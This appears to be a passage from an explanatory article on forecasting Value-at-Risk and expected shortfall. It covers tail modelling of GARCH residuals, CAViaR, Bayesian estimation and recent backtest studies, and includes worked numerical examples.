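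Here b sets the scale of the losses beyond u, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. In 2000, Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey proposed applying this to GARCH residuals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residual losses exceed 1.14, with b = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2. The 1% loss is 2.60 and the 0.1% loss is 4.92, which give VaRs of 4.4% and 8.4% after multiplying by the volatility. With ξ = 0.1, the VaRs would be 4.2% and 6.9%. The estimate of ξ therefore matters much more at 0.1% than at 1%, and it is based on only the 100 residuals beyond the threshold.

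CAViaR, which Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli introduced in 2004, models the quantile directly and needs no variance equation. One version is

VaR(t+1) = c₀ + c₁·VaR(t) + c₂·|r(t)|

The forecaster chooses the coefficients by minimising the pinball loss at the desired level. With c₀ = 0.05, c₁ = 0.90 and c₂ = 0.25, a 5% fall raises the VaR from 2.4% to 3.5%. The method does not assume a distribution for returns, but it still assumes a fixed rule for how the quantile changes. At the 1% level, few observations lie beyond the quantile to guide the fit.

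Fu (2026), in *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall*, points out that in a GARCH model with a fixed innovation distribution and a mean return of zero, Expected Shortfall (the average loss beyond the VaR) is always the same multiple of the VaR. At the 1% level, that multiple is 1.15 with normal innovations and 1.32 with Student-t innovations with 5 degrees of freedom. The model therefore cannot represent a crisis in which losses beyond the VaR become larger relative to the VaR. Fu adds a separate equation for the gap between Expected Shortfall and the VaR, and reports better forecasts for Bitcoin than those from GARCH-type models.

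### What Bayesian estimation adds

A plug-in VaR treats the estimated volatility as exact, which causes proportionally larger errors for rarer losses. Suppose tomorrow's volatility is equally likely to be 0.8% or 1.2%, but the forecaster uses 1% and normal quantiles. Losses will exceed the 5% VaR on 5.3% of days, the 1% VaR on 1.4% and the 0.1% VaR on 0.25%. A Bayesian forecast averages over plausible parameter values, so it includes this extra risk.

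Ardia and colleagues tested the idea on eight share indices, with about 2,000 forecasts for each. They fitted eight GARCH-type models with skewed, heavy-tailed innovations to each index, giving 64 combinations. For the 1% VaR, Bayesian forecasts had significantly too many exceptions in 11 of the 64 cases under a one-sided test, compared with 19 for maximum likelihood. For the 5% VaR, the evidence was mixed, as the example would suggest.

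The choice of model mattered at least as much. At the 1% level, the GJR models had very few rejections with either method, while EGARCH did poorly with both. In a second test on four of the indices, an equally weighted average of the Bayesian distributions from all eight models tended to give the best VaR forecasts.

### Recent backtests

Recent backtests do not agree on how well GARCH forecasts the tail:

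- *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) tested 5% VaR forecasts for the S&P 500 from 2020 to 2024. Losses exceeded the VaR on 10.3% of days for GARCH with Student-t innovations, 6.0% for a Bayesian dynamic linear model and 5.4% for a neural network.
- *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (2026) reports exceedance rates close to the stated 5% for most CAViaR models between March 2008 and November 2025. Two versions that added the effects of other markets in a different way had too many exceptions.
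- *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) compares methods over 50 replications at four tail levels. GARCH and Realized GARCH generally had too many exceptions, while the new models, which also use intraday data, stayed close to the stated rates.
- *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) tested TimesFM on the S&P 100 index and 91 of its shares. It concludes that GARCH and empirical quantiles fell notably behind.

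The 10.3% figure seems too high to be typical of GARCH. If returns were normal, it would mean that actual volatility was about 30% higher than forecast, yet GARCH raises its forecasts soon after large moves. The choice between a normal and a Student-t distribution can't explain the figure, because both give almost the same 5% VaR. In Ardia and colleagues' tests, the GJR models' 5% VaR forecasts had acceptable exceedance rates on all eight indices with Bayesian estimation, and on at least six with maximum likelihood. A problem in fitting or updating this particular GARCH model is therefore a more likely cause.

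The favourable result for TimesFM is the main evidence that a foundation model can forecast tails better than GARCH. It needs to be confirmed with newer models and on data from after they were trained. Three of these four studies propose or promote a rival to GARCH. Bao and colleagues quote Poon and Granger's warning that researchers might not submit such a comparison for publication if their preferred method lost.

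Longer tests would help, but they need many days of data. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated forecasters who understated both VaR and Expected Shortfall at levels beyond 99%. It usually needed a large sample to detect even quite large understatements. In the hardest case, 6,000 trading days (about 24 years) were not enough to detect the error with 90% probability.
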